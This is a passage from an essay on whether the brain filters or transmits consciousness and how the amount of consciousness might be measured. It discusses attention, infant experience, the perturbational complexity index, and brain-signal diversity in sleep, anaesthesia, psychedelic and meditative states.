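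A transmission theorist can also explain any change in the amount of experience after it happens, by saying that an injury or a drug closed the valve if experience decreased, or opened it if experience increased. The theory would be more informative if it predicted which changes to a brain would open the valve. James thought one kind of evidence favoured transmission. Mediums seemed to know things they could not have learned through their senses, and such knowledge might already exist in a wider consciousness. This would be good evidence if the reports were reliable, but psychical research has not produced results that other scientists can reproduce.

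If there is only one consciousness, we still have to explain why there are separate subjects at all, and why one person can't feel another's toothache. Bekkers and Ciaunica call this the dissociation problem and list it as the main challenge for analytic idealism. A whirlpool illustrates how something can have its own shape without being made of separate stuff, but water constantly flows in and out of a whirlpool, whereas pains do not seem to move from one person to the next. Bekkers and Ciaunica place the boundary of a subject at the boundary of a self-maintaining organism. This locates the boundary but doesn't explain why experience on one side should be hidden from the other.

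In the preface to the second edition of *Human Immortality*, James said that there might be many minds behind ordinary consciousness rather than one. Each person's ordinary consciousness could be an extract from their own larger self. This view avoids having to divide a single universal mind into people, but it assumes separate subjects from the start and doesn't explain the division between each person's larger self and ordinary self.

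James's notes include an older picture of the division, by the psychologist Gustav Fechner. He represented the activity underlying every mind as one continuous line of waves, with a horizontal threshold running across it. Each crest above the threshold is a separate consciousness, and its height is the intensity of that consciousness. The crests remain connected below the threshold, where there is no individual experience. If the whole line rose until the valleys were above the threshold, the separate minds would become one.

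In Fechner's picture, the same change could make consciousness more intense and reduce the number of minds. Fechner saw that this picture does not explain why the parts of one organism share a consciousness while two organisms do not. He asked how a relative difference, such as the parts of an organism being more closely connected, could make an absolute difference. Integrated information theory answers this with its rule about the highest φs, but it does not require a supply of consciousness outside the brain.

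### Filters inside the brain

The brain also filters information, whatever its relation to consciousness. Closer to Truth's *Huxley's Mind-At-Large Filter Theory* cites an estimate that people's behaviour carries about ten bits of information a second, while their senses take in roughly a hundred million times as much. The brain clearly discards or compresses a great deal, but the ten-bit figure is for behaviour, so it doesn't tell us how much people experience.

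The brain filters signals, most of which have not yet become part of anyone's experience. When the eye blocks ultraviolet light, for example, it does not remove an experience of ultraviolet. Blocking signals can even make experience richer. Suppressing the other voices at a loud party lets a listener follow a friend's story when she might otherwise hear only a roar. So we can't infer that someone is less conscious just because more signals are blocked.

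Selective attention is the most familiar filter of this kind. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a video and counted the passes between basketball players. About half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. If attention kept the gorilla out of their experience altogether, it reduced the number of things they experienced, although it may also have made them see the ball and the players more clearly.

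But the viewers may have experienced the gorilla dimly, as one more dark shape at the edge of the game, without registering it well enough to report it. Ned Block argues that consciousness "overflows" access, meaning that people experience more than they can report or use. If he is right about cases like this one, attention made the viewers unable to report the gorilla but only pushed it into the background of their experience. We can't tell from the experiment which happened, because a viewer would say she saw no gorilla either way.

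Sensory gating is more automatic. If someone hears two clicks half a second apart, the brain's early electrical response to the second is usually smaller than its response to the first. The listener still hears both clicks, so a filter can greatly reduce the brain's response to a sound without removing the sound from experience. In some global states, such as sedation, a person may experience a much narrower range of things than usual, so Bayne, Hohwy and Owen treat the gating of contents as one dimension on which these states vary.

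Much of this filtering may depend on the thalamus, near the centre of the brain. Signals from every sense except smell pass through it on their way to the cortex, and a thin layer of cells around it can inhibit them. In 1984 Francis Crick suggested that this layer controls a "searchlight" of attention, selecting which signals the thalamus strengthens. If the thalamus strengthened some signals as much as it weakened others, it would change their relative strength without reducing the total.

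But the thalamus also helps to keep people awake. Electrically stimulating its central part can rouse monkeys while they are still receiving an anaesthetic. A change in the thalamus could therefore shift attention from one thing to another, make an animal more or less conscious, or do both. Researchers who find that two brains differ in how the thalamus filters signals still have to work out which of these effects the difference has.

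The theories of consciousness discussed earlier have different implications for how a filter would affect the amount of consciousness. In global workspace theory, a filter could change what enters the workspace while leaving its capacity the same. If the workspace has room for six items and is always full, even a very strict filter only determines which six get in. A filter so strict that it left places empty would reduce the amount of consciousness, if that amount depends on how much of the workspace is in use.

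In integrated information theory, a filter's effect depends on whether it is part of the complex. The retina is probably outside the complex, so blocking signals there would affect experience only indirectly, by changing the state of the units inside. Rewiring a filter within the complex would directly change the complex's causal structure, so Φ would probably change too.

### The lantern and the spotlight

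Babies may be a real example of minds that filter much less than adults do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued for this in *Why babies are more conscious than we are* (2008), a reply to Block, and in her book *The Philosophical Baby*. She compares adult attention to a spotlight, which picks out one thing and leaves the rest dark, and infant attention to a lantern, which lights up everything around it. The psychologist John Flavell first proposed the metaphor, according to a review of the book in *American Scientist*.

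Gopnik argues that babies are conscious of more than adults are, and are therefore more conscious. An adult learning to skydive is vividly aware of every movement, but the movements become nearly automatic with practice. Because babies have few such routines, much more of what happens to them is new. She writes in Edge that adults are not really better at paying attention, but "better at not paying attention". In an interview with Scientific American, she adds that young brains have plenty of the chemicals that enhance attention in adults, while the chemicals that dampen activity have not yet taken full effect.

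That last step relies on richness as the measure of consciousness, with all the problems that brings. But a lantern need not give out more light than a spotlight, just as Lee's dim, wide beam can match his bright, narrow one. Suppose that each lamp gives 100 units of light in a room with 20 objects:

| | Spotlight | Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| **Light on each object** | 81 on one, 1 on each of the others | 5 on every object |
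| **Total light** | 100 | 100 |
| **Light on the brightest object** | 81 | 5 |
| **Objects visible if seeing one takes 2 units** | 1 | 20 |
| **Objects visible if seeing one takes 6 units** | 1 | 0 |

If attention works like this, the baby and the adult have the same total amount of attention and differ only in how they spread it. Whether the baby is conscious of more things than the adult depends on how much attention a thing needs before someone experiences it. If it needs only a little, the baby experiences everything in the room, but if it needs slightly more than the baby gives each thing, the baby experiences nothing. The adult has the more intense experience in both cases.

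This would be close to the strong claim, because a baby's brain differs from an adult's in lasting ways, and the difference in focus would affect everything they experienced. However, the example assumes that the totals are equal, and nobody has measured them. Judging by her remarks about brain chemistry, Gopnik would probably expect the baby's total to be higher. But young babies see much less sharply than adults, so they may take in more of a room but less of each thing in it. Counting details instead of objects could therefore give the adult the higher total.

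Other measures give different results. A baby and an adult who are both wide awake may be equally conscious in the clinical sense, and they are also equal if we count streams of experience and each has only one. We can't infer which of them has more subjectivity from how wide or narrow their focus is, unless attention is part of what makes someone conscious.

Gopnik also compares babies to adults who are travelling. A traveller in an unfamiliar city takes in a great deal at once and seems more vividly conscious as a result. In *Are Babies More Conscious than Adults?* (2007), Schwitzgebel reports her suggestion that four days in New Guinea might contain more consciousness, and leave more memories, than four months at home. But the memories are weak evidence of more consciousness, because someone who remembers little of an ordinary Tuesday may have experienced it fully and had no reason to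 store it. Babies are the clearest example, since they grow up to remember almost nothing of a period that Gopnik thinks was unusually full of experience.

A traveller also brings an adult mind to the new city. She sees a tram, a market and a man selling fish, even if these ones are new to her. James thought that a baby's experience was a "blooming buzzing confusion", which would mean that the baby doesn't experience separate objects. However, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes later research that found evidence of structured abilities early in life. If babies do experience separate objects, the lantern is a better image than James's confusion, but these abilities alone do not show what a baby's experience is like.

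It is not even certain that young babies are conscious. *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023) explains that some theorists think consciousness is present at birth or even in the last three months of pregnancy, while others think it requires abilities that children are unlikely to have before their first birthday. Slate's *What's Inside a Big Baby Head* (2009) raises a third possibility, that consciousness emerges gradually and is still emerging after birth. If so, a newborn would be less conscious than an adult, no matter how widely its attention was spread.

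Adults who can widen their attention would give better evidence than babies. According to Schwitzgebel, Gopnik thinks that a baby's experience may resemble certain kinds of meditation, in which people give up any single focus and become aware of everything at once. A meditator can compare this with her usual way of attending and say whether the room still seemed to have a centre and a periphery. She would find it harder to say whether she had become more conscious, because the same amount of consciousness, spread more widely, might seem to her fuller or fainter.

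## Altered states as a test

Researchers can supplement a meditator's report with a measurement of her brain. If experience were very different in two states while a trustworthy measure of the amount of consciousness stayed level, that would be evidence that quality can vary while amount stays fixed. Researchers have taken such measurements from people who were asleep, anaesthetised or on psychedelic drugs.

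Altered states test the weak claim more directly than the strong one, because the strong claim is about lasting differences between architectures and a drug changes one brain for a few hours. But the drug does change how neurons affect one another, so taking it is closer to a change in architecture than looking at a wall of a different colour is. The same person also experiences both the ordinary and the altered state and can compare them afterwards.

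### The response to a magnetic pulse

The most successful measure so far is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Casali (2013) introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* to help doctors find out whether patients who cannot respond are conscious.

A coil beside the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that activates a small area of the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings, which removes most of the unrelated activity. They then estimate where in the cortex the response occurred, and draw up a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment. Each cell contains a 1 if the pulse caused significant activity there at that moment, and a 0 otherwise. They compress the grid as a computer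 compresses a file. PCI is the compressed size, adjusted for the proportion of 1s and 0s.

A high score requires a response that is widespread and varied. Casali's team, which included Tononi, tested one person awake and then in non-REM sleep early in the night, when consciousness tends to fade. When the person was awake, the pulse caused different patterns of activity in many areas, and PCI was 0.51. During sleep, the same pulse caused only a short, local response, and PCI fell to 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a large wave across the sleeping cortex, but most areas responded in much the same way, so the grid was easy to compress and PCI was only 0.23.

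The team found these values in healthy people:

| State | PCI |
|---|---|
| **Awake** | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| **REM sleep, with a dream reported (one person)** | 0.46 |
| **Light sedation with propofol** | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| **Non-REM sleep** | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| **Deep sedation with midazolam** | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| **Anaesthesia with propofol** | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| **Anaesthesia with xenon** | 0.12 to 0.31 |

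Everyone who had lost consciousness scored 0.31 or less, and researchers now often use 0.31 as a cut-off. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who could communicate only by moving their eyes, scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Six patients in a vegetative state scored between 0.19 and 0.31.

PCI is therefore good at distinguishing conscious people from unconscious people, but this doesn't make it a good measure of how conscious someone is. The intermediate scores of people under light sedation suggest that it may be one, but those people were also less alert, and responded only when someone called their name loudly or prodded them. Among the 32 healthy people who were awake, the highest score was about one and a half times the lowest, and nobody supposes that the highest scorer was one and a half times as conscious as the lowest.

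### Dreams

People who are dreaming have experiences while unresponsive. The dreamer in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, had a PCI within the waking range. People given enough ketamine for surgery also stop responding, but often describe vivid dreams afterwards. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) re-examines data from 15 people who received xenon, propofol or ketamine. Those given xenon or propofol remembered no experience, and their PCI was lower than when they were awake. Those given ketamine always reported having been conscious, and their PCI stayed above 0.31.

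Dreaming can be very different from waking experience. For example, a dreamer may find herself in a new place without noticing any break. A PCI score above the cut-off only indicates that someone is conscious. If PCI also measured the amount of consciousness, these results would suggest that dreaming and waking can involve similar amounts. However, the single dreamer's score of 0.46 was near the bottom of the waking range, so it is weak evidence that dreamers are exactly as conscious as people who are awake.

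### The diversity of spontaneous activity

Researchers can also measure how varied the brain's activity is without stimulating it. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017) did this in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, using recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. They turned the signal from each of 90 places in the brain into a string of digits, with a 1 whenever the signal was stronger than its own average and a 0 whenever it was weaker. Two seconds of recording gave 1,200 digits for each place.

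A program then cuts the string into pieces, each as short as possible without repeating an earlier one. It cuts 0000000000 into four pieces: 0, 00, 000 and 0000. It cuts 0100011011 into six: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. More pieces mean a more diverse signal. The researchers divided the number of pieces by the number they got after shuffling the same digits at random, which put the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

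Like PCI, this kind of diversity falls in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics. But pure noise gets the highest possible score. *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* (Farnes, Juel and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary brain in which a separate noise generator drives each neuron. This brain would get the highest diversity score, but it seems unlikely that it could support consciousness. Its PCI would be low, because a pulse would not spread from one neuron to the next and averaging would remove most of the noise.

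### Psychedelics and ketamine

Schartner and colleagues compared recordings of people on a drug with recordings of the same people on a placebo. The participants received intravenous LSD (75 micrograms), psilocybin (2 milligrams) or ketamine (a low dose), and kept their eyes open.

Two later experiments also measured PCI. Farnes and colleagues gave ten people ketamine, slowly increasing the dose until both the participant and the anaesthetist were sure it was having an effect. The typical final rate was 0.7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per hour, and everyone stayed conscious. In *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* (2023), Ort, Smallridge and colleagues gave 22 people capsules of psilocybin on one day and a placebo on another, two weeks apart. The average dose was 225 micrograms per kilogram, and neither the participants nor the researchers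 were told which capsule was which.

| | Drug and number of people | PCI | Spontaneous diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schartner and colleagues** | LSD, 15 | Not measured | Higher in 14 people |
| **Schartner and colleagues** | Ketamine, 19 | Not measured | Higher in all 19 |
| **Schartner and colleagues** | Psilocybin, 14 | Not measured | Higher in 12, but not statistically significant for the group |
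| **Farnes and colleagues** | Ketamine, 10 | 0.53 before the drug, 0.55 during it; not a significant change | Higher |
| **Ort and colleagues** | Psilocybin, 22 | No significant change at any of three places on the cortex | Higher with eyes closed; no significant change with eyes open |

Experience did change in these experiments. In the psilocybin experiment, scores rose on ten of the eleven scales of a standard questionnaire. People felt more at one with their surroundings and more detached from their bodies, and ordinary things seemed to have new meanings. These look like changes in how experience is given. But people also saw patterns and scenes that weren't there, which is a change in what they experienced. So if PCI measured the amount of consciousness and had stayed exactly level, these experiments would support the weak claim but would not isolate the kind of difference the strong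 claim is about.

The two measures also diverged less clearly than the table suggests. Ort and colleagues measured PCI only while participants had their eyes open, and in that condition psilocybin did not significantly raise diversity either. Schartner and colleagues' participants also had their eyes open and showed no significant rise in diversity on psilocybin. Only the ketamine experiment found a rise in diversity without a significant change in PCI under comparable conditions.

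### What a divergence would show

Farnes and colleagues suggest that PCI reflects the brain's capacity for consciousness, while spontaneous diversity reflects how complex the contents of consciousness are. On this view, ketamine made people's experience more complex without making them more conscious.

Their results with open and closed eyes fit this suggestion. On all three of their measures of diversity, closing the eyes lowered diversity by more than ketamine raised it. Casali's team had already found that opening or closing the eyes made no difference to PCI. If diversity measured the amount of consciousness, the participants would have lost more consciousness by shutting their eyes than they gained from the drug. It is more natural to say that they lost some visual content.

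But if diversity reflects the complexity of what people experience, people with larger increases should report more complex experiences. The evidence for this is mixed. Schartner and colleagues found that people whose diversity rose more on ketamine tended to report a stronger experience and a more vivid imagination. On psilocybin, the two people whose diversity did not rise reported the weakest effects. However, Farnes and colleagues found a significant correlation only with anxiety, and they tested so many correlations that one could easily have appeared by chance. Ort and colleagues found no strong correlation with any of the scales.

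The extra diversity might instead be noise. Ort and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, in which the drug makes ongoing activity more chaotic but doesn't change the brain's ability to support complex interactions. They also suggest that diversity rises partly because the brain's regular rhythms, which are repetitive and so easy to compress, become weaker. Schartner and colleagues checked for this and concluded that weaker rhythms explained only part of the increase they found.

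Alternatively, two changes might cancel out. Farnes and colleagues note that low doses of ketamine weaken the influence that some areas at the front and back of the brain have on each other. If the drug made activity more varied but less integrated, PCI could stay the same. Calling the two states equally conscious would then depend on how PCI weighs variety against integration. Comparing the crow with the person raised the same difficulty.

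Treating "diversity" as one thing that many experiments have measured is also risky. Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Psychedelics and Consciousness* that studies of psychedelics have calculated the brain's "entropy", or disorder, in very different ways, from electrical and magnetic rhythms to slow changes in blood oxygen. These methods may pick up different brain processes and different kinds of noise. Yaden and colleagues also mention a report that a common type of antidepressant changes connectivity patterns in brain scans much as psychedelics do, although people who take antidepressants do not usually have psychedelic experiences.

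### Why an unchanged score is weak evidence

Farnes and colleagues expected PCI to rise and found no significant difference, but that doesn't show PCI stayed the same. They recruited 34 people, but only ten completed the experiment, mostly because it was hard to find the right pulse strength for the others or to get a clear response from them. After analysing the first ten, the researchers judged that more people were unlikely to produce a significant result, so they stopped.

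That was a reasonable decision for researchers looking for a large rise, but ten people are too few to rule out a modest one. The figures they report are compatible with an average change from a fall of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.07. In Casali's data, people who were awake and people who had lost consciousness differed by 0.32 on average, so a rise of 0.07 would be more than a fifth of that difference. To show that PCI stayed level, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a change counts as no change, then test enough people to rule out anything larger.

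Ort and colleagues tested more people and included a placebo, though people can often tell when they have taken a psychedelic. They also found no significant change in PCI, but the average was slightly higher on psilocybin, as it was on ketamine. The two experiments are at least as consistent with a small increase as with no increase.

Each person's scores may also vary considerably. Farnes and colleagues calculated that less than a third of the variation in PCI came from stable differences between people. The rest came from differences between the same person's scores with and without ketamine. However, *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* (2021) cites a preprint that found PCI to be highly reliable. Both findings could be right if ketamine raised PCI in some people and lowered it in others. The average would then stay nearly level even though most people's PCI had changed, so it would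 not show that anyone was equally conscious in both states.

### Whether the psychedelic state is higher

Schartner and colleagues place the psychedelic state above ordinary wakefulness on a scale of signal diversity, but they warn against calling it a "higher" state without qualification. The rise in diversity is therefore not clear support for Huxley's idea that mescaline opened a valve and let more consciousness through.

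Tim Bayne, who joined Hohwy and Owen in arguing against ranking global states, and the neuroscientist Olivia Carter reject that description altogether. *Altered consciousness isn't higher consciousness* (Farrow, 2018) summarises their argument that the psychedelic state is higher in some ways and lower in others. Psychedelics increase the "bandwidth" of perception, making colours more vivid, for example, but they also impair attention and critical thinking, so people may struggle to explain what a proverb means.

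Someone who believes in a single scale could reply that the gains and losses might balance out somewhere in the middle. Farrow answers that it makes little sense to ask whether some changes, such as a feeling of oneness or a weakened sense of time, are a move up or down that scale.

This is a good reason not to call the psychedelic state higher, but it doesn't show that the amount of consciousness is the same as usual. Bayne also thinks psychedelics are a problem for global workspace theory and integrated information theory, because he takes both to rely on a single scale. Barrett and colleagues would disagree about integrated information theory, since they think its supporters can describe a person's overall state with several quantities.

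Fortier-Davy and Millière, in *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states* (2020), agree that a single scale is inadequate, but doubt that there is one psychedelic state to compare with being awake. At doses of 25 to 75 micrograms of LSD, the world generally seems strange but not distorted. Up to about 150 micrograms, real objects may seem to change shape, and above that, people may see things that aren't there. They cite one person who took around 500 micrograms and could barely see anything. So a drug that makes perception richer at one dose may make it much poorer at another. Effects can also reverse within minutes, as when a high dose of DMT causes intense bodily sensations and then suddenly removes all feeling of having a body.

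They also raise a dilemma about combining the dimensions. Bayne and Carter seem to assume that the psychedelic state would be higher only if it were higher on every dimension. Suppose that Alice is richer and taller than Bob and has higher blood pressure. She is not "higher" than Bob overall, because wealth, height and blood pressure do not combine into a single measure. If the dimensions of consciousness are like this, even a state that was higher than ordinary wakefulness on all of them would not be higher overall. But if they are more like happiness, mental health and a sense of meaning, which all contribute to well-being, it should be possible to combine them. A large gain in perception could then outweigh a small loss in attention, and the psychedelic state might be higher overall.

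Bayne and Carter could avoid the dilemma by adopting the cautious rule for combining dimensions, which ranks one state above another only if the first scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. They would have to accept that some states are higher than others, but they could still deny that the psychedelic state is one of the higher ones.

A harder question for multidimensional accounts of consciousness is how many dimensions there are. Fortier-Davy and Millière suggest adding the sense of reality, since people take the hallucinations caused by some drugs to be real, but usually not those caused by others. Researchers could also divide perception into vision, hearing and touch. Without a principled way to count dimensions, no one can say how many a drug leaves unchanged, or whether two people score the same on all of them.

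### Experience without content

Some experienced meditators report periods in which they were aware without being aware of anything in particular. They say they had no sights, sounds or thoughts, and sometimes no sense of passing time. If they are right, a person can be awake and conscious while the richness of her experience is close to zero. Anyone who measures consciousness by richness would have to call her barely conscious, but meditators often describe these periods as unusually clear.

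These reports are hard to assess because meditators give them afterwards. If nothing appeared in the experience, it is unclear what they are remembering. A brief loss of consciousness might leave a similar impression. They may also have experienced something faint, such as a sense of open space, that they didn't think of as content.

PCI could help distinguish these possibilities. A score below 0.31 would be evidence that she had briefly lost consciousness, while a score in the waking range would be evidence that she had not. There is little evidence of this kind. Ort and colleagues mention a study in which researchers applied magnetic pulses to the brain of one expert meditator, and the strength of fast rhythms in the response changed as the meditator moved between meditative states. However, the strength of these rhythms is not a measure of how much consciousness there is.

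Meditators and people on psychedelics also describe losing their sense of self, but two people who report this may have had quite different experiences. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* distinguishes the sense of being a body from people's thoughts about themselves and their lives. Psychedelics and meditation can disrupt each to a different degree. One person might stop thinking about her past and plans but still feel located in her body, while another no longer feels where her body ends.

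Contentless experience is a poor test of the strong claim. It would be a striking change in quality, but the person would also have lost nearly everything she normally experiences. A meditator who still saw the whole room, but without any focus, would be a better test.

### Proxies for Φ

Gallimore (2015), in *Restructuring consciousness*, used integrated information theory to explain how psychedelics could change both the level of consciousness and its structure. If the theory is true, the level of consciousness is Φ, so the unchanged PCI is evidence against a change in level only if it is evidence that Φ is also unchanged.

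But PCI is only a proxy for Φ, as Barrett and colleagues argue, not an approximation with a known margin of error. Researchers can reduce the error in PCI itself by using more pulses and participants, but this does not reduce the unknown gap between PCI and Φ.

Researchers have related PCI to an earlier version of Φ in small networks of logic gates. This is encouraging, but results for other proxies suggest caution. In a comparison of several on simple simulated systems, the same change often raised some and lowered others. When two proxies move in opposite directions, at most one can be tracking Φ, and someone with only one measurement would not know whether it was the right one.

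According to Barrett and colleagues, the proxies also reflect at most two of the six properties that integrated information theory attributes to every experience. PCI's success in detecting consciousness is compatible with weaker versions of the theory, and arguably with global workspace theory. On a workspace theory, an unchanged PCI might mean that the brain could still broadcast information widely, and would not be evidence about Φ.
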